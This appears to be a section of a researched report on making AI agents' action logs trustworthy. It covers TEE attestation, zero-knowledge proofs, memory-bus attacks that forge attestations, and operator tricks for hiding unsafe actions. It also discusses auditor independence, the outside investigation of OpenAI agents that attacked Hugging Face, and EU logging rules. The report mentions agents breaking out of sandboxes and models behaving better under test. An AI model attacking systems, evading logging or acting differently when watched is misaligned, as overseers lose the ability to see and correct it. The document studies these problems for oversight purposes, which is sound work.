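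The paper's text describes a signed statement that covers the result, but its pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test. This is probably a slip, but it needs fixing before anyone builds on the paper. If someone followed the pseudocode exactly, an operator could publish a false score beside a valid statement.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and replies to provocative messages. The researchers compared the TEE with two ordinary processors and a GPU.

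| | TEE | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | Ordinary processor, same hourly price | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the model's numbers | 4-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Dollars per 100,000 tokens | 5.80 | 2.61 | 3.01 | 0.12 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

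The TEE cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure compares an ordinary processor with the GPU.) Most of the difference comes from running a language model without a GPU, not from attestation. The TEE was only about 10% slower than an ordinary processor with the same number of cores, though it cost about twice as much because it needed a larger machine.

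At these speeds, the method works for short questions but is too slow for agents. A million-token transcript, shorter than many from the July attack, would take more than six days to generate in the TEE, compared with less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

The TEE did not cause the lower accuracy either, since the ordinary processors scored about the same. The GPU ran a more precise version of the model with a different input length limit. Badly formatted answers may also explain much of the gap, because the TEE's score rises to 57.4% when answers the scoring program couldn't read are excluded. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points.

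The first step proves that the 4-bit model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In the TEE, 12 of 500 replies were toxic, compared with 13 of 500 on the GPU. The similar counts are reassuring, but 500 replies are far too few to rule out a difference in rare behaviour. If users get the full model, the audit should test that model, which requires a GPU if the model is large.

### TEEs that include a GPU

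Nvidia's GPUs have supported *confidential computing*, which means running programs in TEEs, since the H100. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, reports that the H100's confidential mode became generally available in June 2024 and that the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips also support it. A confidential GPU works with a TEE on the main processor. The two encrypt everything they send each other, and each produces its own attestation.

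*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves its own memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted, while the Blackwell generation encrypts both. The links matter because large models need several GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that confidential GPUs could not yet work together, but Asad and Grunseid ran models of up to 397 billion parameters across eight of them in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

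Asad and Grunseid ran each workload on one machine with confidential mode on and off. With it on, well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3% of their speed when serving a model, and training lost 10 to 13%. Standard software without adjustments lost 30 to 40%. The slowdown comes mainly from the instructions the processor sends to the GPU. Each one takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and a model may need nearly 200 per step. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the instructions one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one recorded batch.

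The researchers work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they did not measure attestation or start-up time. The survey gives similar figures for the H100, with a loss of under 7% on an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none on a 70-billion-parameter one. An evaluator that tests many models might lose more, because *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which switching between models took longer in confidential mode. Even so, speed is no longer a good reason to refuse an attested test.

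Companies already sell this technology, but mostly to keep customers' data private. The survey lists a preview service from Microsoft's Azure, a design paper by Anthropic, and production services from smaller providers such as Tinfoil and NEAR AI Cloud. The services let customers check that the provider can't read their prompts. Using the same hardware to show a regulator which program counted the unsafe actions would require an agreed logging program and a public list of its measurements, which are more the job of auditors than of chip makers.

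A system planned by OpenAI could make attested counting more important. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previews Private Safety Processing, which looks for risks that appear only across several interactions. An automated reviewer examines the customer's encrypted records. The customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. If OpenAI published a count of these alerts, its staff couldn't check most of them, and neither could an auditor who relied on OpenAI's records. Readers would have to trust the reviewing program, so it would help to know exactly which program it was. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 talk, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, describes using confidential computing and attestation for safety guardrails as an open area of exploration.

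### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A *zero-knowledge proof* of inference lets others check a model's output without relying on the manufacturer's key. The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, similar to a hash. With each output, it produces a proof that a model with those weights computes that output from that input. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights, and the operator has no practical way to prove a false result, even on hardware it built itself.

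The proof shows that the model asked for the email tool, but not whether the harness sent the email or what the harness wrote in the log. An attestation can cover more because a TEE can run the model, the harness and the logger together.

The main obstacle is time. A model runs its network once for each token it produces, and each run is called a *forward pass*. *DiFR* (2025) reports that a proof system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, after taking 986 seconds to commit to the model. Proving 2,000 tokens one at a time would take more than 18 days, though the proof could probably be faster because a single forward pass over a finished reply can, in principle, check all its tokens together. Another system took about 2,646 seconds per token on a 7-billion-parameter model.

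Newer results are better but hard to compare. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the 183-kilobyte proof took 2.36 seconds to check. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proofs for three sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, took 104 to 526 seconds for 16 tokens of text on an ordinary processor. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) has the fastest result for a large model, at 130.6 seconds for a 512-token input to a 13-billion-parameter model. But it is designed to prove how a developer trained a model, and the time includes only the operations that its method covers.

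The largest model in any of these papers has 13 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the largest model that Asad and Grunseid ran on confidential GPUs.

The 2026 paper on lightweight proofs also proposes a weaker but much faster check, in which the operator commits to every intermediate value in the computation and reveals only those along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12, although the proof grows to about 3.4 megabytes. A single check can miss a wrong value elsewhere in the network, so an auditor would have to repeat the check on other paths.

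An auditor could also ask for full proofs of only a few replies. If the operator had used a different model for 10% of its calls, checking proofs for 29 randomly chosen calls would have a 95% chance of catching it, by the same calculation as for planted actions. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each proof would take 388 seconds, so all 29 would take just over three hours. But the auditor would have to draw the sample from a list of all the calls, and the operator could have left some off.

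## What can an operator who owns the machine still do?

With remote attestation, a regulator trusts a chip instead of the operator, but the operator may own the chip. Chip makers designed the technology mainly for cloud computing, where a customer rents a machine and may not trust the company that hosts it. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021) write in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* that most cloud hosts want to offer a service that customers can use without relying on the host to keep their data secret. In a security review of Intel's TDX, Google (2023) valued TDX for assuring customers that Google could not read their virtual machines, even with full control of the software underneath.

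A cloud customer who worries about the host's software and administrators still relies on the host's guards to keep strangers away from the hardware. Guards may not offer the same protection against an operator suspected of hiding unsafe actions, because that operator may own the building and employ them.

The chip makers say that they don't protect against this kind of physical attack. In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) wrote that attempts at "attacking the DDR bus while the VM is actively running" are "out of scope". The DDR bus is the set of wires between the processor and memory. Intel says that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". A regulator that relies on attestation from a machine in the operator's own building is therefore exposed to attacks that the chip makers exclude.

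### Three cheap attacks

An operator who owns the machine can attack it by fitting a device between the processor and its memory. AMD's white paper called such attacks very complex and said they needed considerable resources, but in autumn 2025 two groups of researchers published three cheap attacks of this kind. One group published WireTap and TEE.fail, and the other published Battering RAM.

| Attack | Hardware | What the researchers obtained | Cost of equipment |
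|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, an older TEE, on servers with DDR4 memory | Attestation keys, in under 45 minutes | Under 1,000 dollars |
| Battering RAM | The same | The ability to read and change protected memory | 50 to 1,000 dollars |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, in about 15 minutes, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine | Under 1,000 dollars |

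The range for Battering RAM comes from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), which gives a single range for the equipment used in both September attacks. The times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by someone at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs.

Anyone who holds an attestation key can sign a statement that a piece of software is running when it is not. In the email example, the operator could write a harness that never logs the message to the stranger, then sign a statement that the approved harness is running. The regulator's checks of the certificate, the nonce and the measurement would all pass. Keeping the machine's software up to date would not help, because in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues took the keys from machines that Intel rated as fully updated. According to the Ritual author, they also forged a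 statement with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level.

The researchers also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running the workload without any protection. They presented an attestation from a GPU in another computer as if it came from the one they were using. A developer could do the same by giving an auditor an attestation from a GPU with the approved model while a different model answered the auditor's questions.

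On AMD machines, researchers have extracted signing keys from a standard cryptography program running inside a protected virtual machine. An operator who extracted an approved logging program's key this way could leave the program running and use the key to sign false entries elsewhere.

Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 170,000 dollars for the equipment, but they bought theirs second-hand. Even 170,000 dollars would be small for an operator that stood to lose 2 million dollars by reporting honestly, as in the earlier example. Secrecy is probably the larger obstacle. Someone has to buy the device, fit it and use the stolen key, so a company would need several employees to keep quiet. But the operator needs the device only once, to extract the key. It can then remove the device and forge statements from any computer.

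### Why server memory is easier to attack

All three attacks exploit *deterministic encryption*, as *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains. On current servers, the encrypted value c that the processor writes to memory depends only on a key K, the address a and the data x:

c = E(K, a, x)

If a program writes the same data to the same address again, the ciphertext c is the same. Someone who watches the wires can see c repeat and, if the data has few possible values, can work out what the data is. Someone who can also write to the memory can carry out a *replay*, putting back an old c that the processor will accept as current.

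Intel's earlier SGX processors, for laptops and desktops, did not have these weaknesses. They kept counters that revealed when memory held an old value, and protected the counters with a tree whose top level was inside the chip. Each added level let the chip protect eight times as much memory but increased memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel wanted to go from 512 megabytes of protected memory to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. That would have taken four more levels. Johnson and colleagues explain that Intel dropped the tree from its servers to save bandwidth and storage.

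The table shows what protection Intel claims against an attacker with physical access. The first column of answers comes from Johnson and colleagues, and the other two come from Intel's April 2026 technical paper.

| Protection | Earlier SGX design | Servers, ordinary mode | Servers, integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read the memory | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Nobody can change it unnoticed | Yes | No | Partly |
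| Nobody can replay old contents | Yes | No | No |

"Partly" in the first row means that the encryption protects against someone who sees each encrypted value only once, but an owner can watch for as long as it likes.

### What the chip makers have changed

Neither Intel nor AMD treated the attacks as flaws to fix. Intel said it would not issue a CVE, the usual public identifier for a vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It kept the same position for its newer processors, up to the Xeon 6, in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced no mitigations in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". It had given the same answer a month earlier in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which doesn't name Battering RAM but credits all four researchers whom Intel thanks for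 it.

Intel recommends its integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. It stores a short check value with each block of memory, in space that would otherwise hold error-correction data, which makes the machine somewhat less reliable. It can detect an attacker who changes the memory, but not one who only reads it, as in the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks.

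Software can hide repeated values by mixing fresh random data into everything it writes, but this takes extra storage. A logging program could protect its own signing key this way, but only Intel could do it for the program that holds the attestation key. AMD's newest servers hide encrypted memory from the host's software, but Chuang and colleagues read it from the wires. Intel has told them that no update can change the encryption hardware in existing processors, so a server bought today will probably stay vulnerable for as long as anyone uses it.

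In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, derive their attestation keys. The attack requires no physical access, but the attacker must have full control of the host's software and be able to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. Every owner can do both, and so might an intruder or an agent that had broken out of its sandbox and taken over the host.

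### What a perfect chip would still allow

Even if a manufacturer solved all these problems, the operator would still have five ways to make an attested log understate the truth. The attestation would be genuine in every case.

The operator can run the agent on another computer that sends no records to anyone. The attested machines' records would still be accurate, but they would cover only those machines' own work. Evidence of the other work has to come from outside, such as from a stranger who received a file, a mail service that has a receipt, or a seller whose records show that the operator bought more chips than it declared.

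**Feeding the logger false inputs.** If the operator runs the mail server, the server can deliver the contract but report to the harness that it rejected the message. The harness accurately records that response, so the log shows a failed attempt. The recipient's copy would reveal the delivery. AMD leaves it to the protected program to check its inputs, and recommends encrypted connections because network traffic passes through unprotected memory. If the harness uses such a connection to an outside mail service, the operator can block the service's reply but not forge one.

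Some inputs arrive before the logger starts. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes start-up tables that the host supplies and the protected machine's operating system executes. Malicious tables can read and change private memory. The firm Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on an AMD machine that it controlled. Intel's firmware can measure these tables, but a measurement is useful only if the reader has an approved value to compare it with. Google's cloud does not publish approved values for these tables.

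**Switching the logger off.** According to AMD's white paper, the host can stop a protected machine at any time, and the machine cannot prevent it. If the harness, the agent's credentials and the logger are all in one protected program, stopping the logger also cuts off the agent's tools. If they are separate, the agent might keep running for an hour without being logged. A receipt from an outside service, dated within that hour, would show that the agent was active.

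**Restoring an old state.** SEV-SNP is designed so that a running machine always reads back the last value it wrote, but this covers memory and not the disk. Disk encryption doesn't help, because an old encrypted copy is still a valid copy. The operator could shut the machine down, restore the disk from before the email, and start again. In a test, it could do so until the agent behaved. If the agent emails the stranger in 30% of attempts, an operator that allows itself three restorations would have to report an unsafe run only

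0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%

of the time. To prevent this, the logger should obtain a number from an outsider before the agent's first action and after every restart. A restored copy would either ask for another number in the middle of run 212 or present one that the outsider had already seen in use. The logger must also refuse to start the agent without one.

**An operator can run approved software that has a bug.** A faulty logger's measurement still matches the one the regulator approved, so the regulator will keep accepting it. Some harnesses lose records when two programs write at once, and an operator that knew of such a bug could trigger it often. Planted unsafe actions would reveal that records were being lost if they ran under the same conditions as the real work. Once someone finds the bug, the regulator also has to remove the faulty version from its approved list.

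### Do the proposed remedies work?

Each remedy for physical attacks and unreported machines costs something and asks the reader to trust someone new.

| Remedy | Main cost | Whom the reader must newly trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting by a third party | Rent, and moving the model off site | The host, its staff and its government |
| Seals and inspections | Supervised repairs | The inspectors and the maker of the seals |
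| Proof of location | A second attestation, and a host willing to certify its machines | Whoever certifies the location |
| Hardware from two vendors | Duplicate machines and approved programs | The second vendor, but only not to collude with the first |
| Key revocation | Honest owners may lose working machines | The vendor, to act promptly |
| Chip accounting | Serial-number records and visits | Chip sellers and whoever does the counting |
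| Traffic accounting | A recording device on every outgoing line | Whoever runs the device and holds its data |

**Hosting by a third party** is the most direct defence against physical attacks, because the operator no longer has the machine. The Ritual author describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. Unless a large host has a stake in the customer, it also has little to gain from helping falsify a log and risks its reputation by doing so. Governments can compel a host to hand over data, which threatens the log's confidentiality more than its accuracy. US agencies issued more than 11,000 secret demands, called national security letters, in 2023.

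The operator also has to prove that it uses the host. According to the same review, attestations from AWS and Microsoft's Azure carry the host's signature, but those from Google's ordinary confidential machines do not. The reviewer could start Google's published firmware on a private computer and get an attestation that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on this. AWS's system, Nitro, does not encrypt memory, so it does not protect against AWS staff with physical access. That matters less here because the untrusted party is the operator, who is AWS's customer.

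**Seals and inspections** have to cover the whole life of the key. An inspector who visits for twelve eight-hour days a year is present about 1% of the time, and the operator can wait until they leave. Opening the machine a year later would reveal nothing if the operator had removed the device. A tamper-evident seal is better because it shows tampering between visits, but the inspector must apply it before the machine creates the key that readers will rely on. On Intel servers, a factory reset gives the machine a new identity, according to the Ritual author. An inspector could seal the machine, watch the reset and put the new identity on an approved list. Any forgery under the old identity would then fail. Every repair that breaks the seal would require repeating this process, which is manageable for 20 logging machines but probably not for 100,000 GPUs.

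**Proof of location** is meant to detect an operator that runs the agent on its own computer and forwards some of the regulator's questions to an untampered machine in the cloud. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines the processor's attestation with a statement from a separate security chip that the host has certified. Both statements cover the same start-up software, and in the stronger version each also attests to a key that ties it to the other. If they don't match, they came from different machines. The paper's implementation runs on Google servers with Intel TDX. AMD's processors can't yet support the method because they don't record which software loads after the machine starts.

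Rezabek and colleagues assume that the host doesn't tamper with its own hardware and that nobody tampered with it before delivery. They call this economically rational for a cloud company, and it probably is. But a developer that owns the data centre certifies the security chip itself, and the proof shows only that the machine is in the developer's own building. Intel's planned Platform Ownership Endorsement has the same limitation, because the machine's owner signs the statement that it controls the machine.

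An industry alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, sends human witnesses instead. That could work in a developer's own building, though a witness sees a machine only on the day of the visit. Sending witnesses is also slow, since one who could verify 50 processors a day would need 200 working days to verify 10,000.

**Hardware from two vendors** gives little protection against an owner, because TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD machines. Attacking both would cost perhaps 2,000 dollars instead of 1,000. Using two vendors helps more against a flaw in one vendor's firmware, or against a vendor that forges statements itself. Johnson and colleagues state that Intel stores a copy of the key from which it derives each processor's attestation identity, although the Ritual author calls it speculative that chip makers keep copies of their processors' secret keys. Someone with access to Intel's copy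 could sign for a machine that had never run the logger.

The two machines also need a task that both can do. They can't both send the same email, but they can both run the safety classifier on the same log entries and compare the labels. If either vendor's hardware is sound, a false label from the other machine will show up as a disagreement.

**Key revocation** works only if the vendor learns that someone has stolen a key, and a careful thief will give no sign of it. AMD tried to limit the damage by tying each key to a firmware version. Every processor has a secret seed, s₂₅₅, and derives lower-numbered seeds by repeated hashing:

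sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware with version number 20 receives only s₂₀, which is 235 hashes below the original. It can compute s₁₉ but not s₂₁, so an attacker who breaks old firmware can't pretend to have installed a newer version, and the regulator only needs to reject old versions. Shen and Qin defeated this scheme by extracting s₂₅₅, which yields the key for every version. An operator with a Milan machine could install old firmware, take the seed, and then claim to run any update that AMD releases. A regulator can still reject all Milan processors, but that excludes honest owners too. Chuang and colleagues say that TEE.fail affects nearly all server TEEs on sale, so rejecting every vulnerable server would leave almost nothing to buy. They suggest a list of individual processors in known safe places instead. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that every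 blockchain network that published a response to the attacks already had some admission control beyond attestation or added it afterwards.

**Chip accounting** is meant to find machines that do not report. Suppose sellers' records show that a developer bought 10,000 processors, and 9,600 of them produce a valid attestation each day. The developer says the other 400 are broken or in storage. If 40 of those are secretly in use, an inspector who asks to see 30 of the 400 at random has about a 96% chance of picking at least one of the 40. But the developer could still rent machines elsewhere or buy them through another company. It could also use a stolen key to make a secretly used processor appear among the 9,600, so the count is reliable only if the keys are physically well protected.

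**Traffic accounting** would put an outsider's recording device on every line out of the building. The device can record when each connection took place, where it went and how much data it carried, though it can't read encrypted messages. An auditor would look for connections that match no log entry. This should work well for a sealed test, which ought to produce no outside traffic. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a server that normally fetched software packages, so an auditor with only traffic volumes might have mistaken some of their traffic for downloads. On an ordinary office network, the auditor would face the false-alarm problem again. The device would also miss actions that produce no outside traffic, such as deleting a file inside the building.

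### A small firm and a frontier developer

A small firm that runs the email agent on rented cloud machines can't attach anything to their memory, and an employee of the host would have to take a large risk to do it for the firm. If the host signs its own attestations, an attested log is therefore decent evidence of what happened on those machines.

The firm's easiest way to cheat is to rent another machine from another host. Attestation can make this harder if only the approved harness can get the password for the firm's email account, for example from a key service that checks measurements before releasing it. An agent on the other machine would then have to use a different account, and recipients would see an unfamiliar address. Someone other than the firm must control the password, because a firm that can reset it can also give it to an unreported agent.

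A frontier developer with its own data centre has the machines, skilled engineers and perhaps the strongest motive to cheat of any operator. A valid attestation from such a developer's unsealed machine is little better as evidence than the developer's own signed statement. It does make cheating riskier for the developer, which can no longer rely on a quiet omission or a software fault. Employees would have to attack the hardware deliberately, and any of them could later report it. That may deter a large company, but a regulator shouldn't count on it when a bad result would delay an important release.

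Sealing the whole data centre is probably impractical. It would be more realistic for an outsider to control a few sealed machines in a small locked room inside it. These machines would run the harness, the logger and the mail server, while the developer's GPUs would stay outside the room. The developer couldn't alter the record of a test without breaking a seal, but it could still connect a more cautious model for the test.

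Ruling out a substitute model requires that the GPUs running the model also be outside the developer's control. For the few most important tests, the developer could rent attested GPUs from a third party, but it would have to trust that host with the model's weights. It may well refuse, since the attacks that let an owner forge a log could also let a host read the weights. Even if it agreed, it could secretly run the agent on its other machines, and only chip records, outside services or the people harmed could reveal this.

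## What makes an outside auditor independent, and what does the law require?

Nearly every remedy for a false log depends on someone other than the operator to hold the checkpoint, plant the dummy file, seal the machine or run the mail server, and then report what they found. If the operator chooses and pays that person, they have a reason to report what the operator wants to hear.

The effect of an auditor's independence is hard to measure for AI because outside audits are few and recent. Researchers have measured it for factory pollution, where a second team can check whether the first auditor told the truth.

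### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules limited a firm to three years in a row at the same factory and let the regulator disqualify firms that filed inaccurate reports. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly 480 dollars) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported.

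Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and chose about half at random for the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
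- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some factories that had stayed under the old system. The auditors there had reported that dust from boiler chimneys was within the legal limit at 93% of factories, but the backchecks found 59% over it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously clustered just under the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings.

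Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at factories where the new rules applied. The old system's problem was therefore mostly its incentives rather than a shortage of honest auditors.

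The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst polluters cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so factories slightly above it had little reason to change. The size of the fall also depends on a few very dirty factories under the old system, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

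The trial tested all four parts together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised that change separately.

### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that picks its own evaluator creates the same conflict of interest, because it can avoid evaluators with a reputation for finding problems. A regulator or an industry fund could instead collect the fees and assign evaluators from an approved list. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Few organisations can test a frontier model, and a developer would want to vet all of them before giving any of them access to its unreleased work.

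Backchecks would need more adaptation. A second team can measure a factory's chimney ten days after the first because the factory is still polluting, but an agent may email a contract to a stranger only once. A second evaluator could reread the same transcripts, which would expose unsafe actions that the first had labelled safe. It could also repeat the test on the same model, but the result would be noisier. Suppose the first evaluator reports one unsafe action in 200 runs and the second finds seven in another 200. Even if the underlying rate were the same in both tests, eight unsafe actions would split at least that unevenly about 7% of the time. One such result would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove that the first evaluator had lied.

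Backchecks are much more effective over many audits than over one. If a second evaluator checks a random 20% of reports and can recognise a false one, an evaluator that files ten false reports has about an 11% chance of escaping every check (0.8¹⁰). This deters an evaluator that expects to keep auditing for a long time, provided someone is willing to remove it from the approved list when it is caught.

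Pollution is also easier to define than unsafe AI behaviour. The dust limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but evaluators applying a rule against sending confidential files could honestly disagree about what is confidential. If they earned more for agreeing with a second reviewer, they might guess what that reviewer would say. Paying for accuracy would make sense only if the safety rule were precise.

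Making auditors independent did not reduce the number of missing reports. In both years of the trial, about 30% of the factories under the new system submitted no audit, much the same as under the old one. The equivalent for an AI operator is a machine that never sends its records to anyone. Factories also knew when auditors would visit and could run their filters on those days, much as a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

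Finally, the factories had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of roughly one in ten of them in the year before the trial. An accurate count of unsafe AI actions will probably change little if nobody can penalize the operator for a high count.

### The terms of the July investigation

OpenAI chose METR and Redwood Research to examine its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and on 29 July the three agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. They covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they hid what they did or worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the design of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the attack. This was a fair question because many of the test's tasks were impossible, although the answer was bound to put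 some of the blame on the test.

OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the safeguards, the extent of the break-in and OpenAI's plans to prevent another one.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. OpenAI let them quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators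 made some changes in response.

One useful safeguard is a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes a removal. OpenAI could delete a fact, but if the deletion mattered and the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe it, the statement would have had to disclose that.

Before the investigation began, METR set out what outside investigators would need to fully explain such an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the requests, and the table below compares them with what OpenAI provided.

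| Access that METR had asked for | What it received in July and August |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, supplied by OpenAI |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, as training was out of scope |
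| Experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None, for the same reason |

METR had said that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish basic facts first. Its six days at OpenAI were closer to the narrower investigation.

### A good precedent or a weak one?

METR argues that the exercise set an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought outsiders in during its own investigation and gave them more than a thousand transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. It also raised their limit for using its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

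The original plan allowed only two days. After each of the first two visits, the investigators wrote a draft describing the gaps in their data, and OpenAI invited them back to fill those gaps. Their freedom to publish the limitations probably gave them some bargaining power, since a company that wants credit for openness has a reason to avoid a published report that its data were incomplete.

The investigators also worried that if a developer suffered for inviting outsiders in, other developers might not invite anyone. METR acknowledges that this concern affected its judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. This is the same pressure that Gujarat's auditors faced, since an investigator that depends on invitations has a reason to be easy to work with, even if it takes no fee.

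Critics of the arrangement compare it unfavourably with transport accident investigations. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, decides what to examine, can compel a company to hand over records, and publishes its findings without the company's approval. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical staff but don't control the conclusions. The team at OpenAI had none of these powers. The critics also point out that the team had only three members, and that the period it reviewed ended before agents took over more of OpenAI's infrastructure.

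The narrow scope seems a more serious problem than the redactions. The published report was unflattering to OpenAI, and readers can see where it removed details. But the report covers only 7 to 13 July, so readers can't learn from it what the agents did in the following week.

The precedent is also not binding. A developer with more to hide could allow outsiders only two days and three questions, or keep them out altogether. The investigators had only one of the four protections in the Gujarat trial, which was that their pay did not depend on what they reported.

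### What the EU requires

A law could give investigators the powers that METR lacked. It could also make an operator keep records that someone else can check.

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the *provider* of an AI system, which develops it, from the *deployer*, which uses it. An operator may be either or both. The Act's logging duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

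The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026. As *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* explains, it delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
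| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority |

None of these articles requires a signature, an outside checkpoint or a record by a second writer. Zhao adds that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim. An operator could therefore meet the logging duties with a text file that its own administrators can edit. If the provider and the deployer are different companies, each may hold some of the logs, and an auditor could compare them. But both sets would come from the same system, so an email that the harness never logged would be missing from both.

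The six-month minimum that the Act sets for keeping logs of high-risk systems is also short. Anthropic found the transcript of its January incident in August, about seven months later. If it had kept the transcript for only six months, the transcript would already have been deleted.

These duties would usually not apply to the email agent in the running example, because ordinary office work is not on the high-risk list. The Act also mostly excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market. A sealed test therefore falls outside the logging rules, even though an operator has the best chance of hiding an unsafe action there.

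Incident reporting under Article 73 covers only *serious incidents*. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that emailed someone's medical records to a stranger might meet the last condition, but one that emailed an ordinary commercial contract probably would not. DLA Piper notes that companies have criticised the definition as vague, and the European Commission has issued draft guidance on how to apply it (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*).

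According to the practical guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most severe categories. The initial report can be incomplete, and the provider must not alter evidence in ways that could spoil a later investigation.

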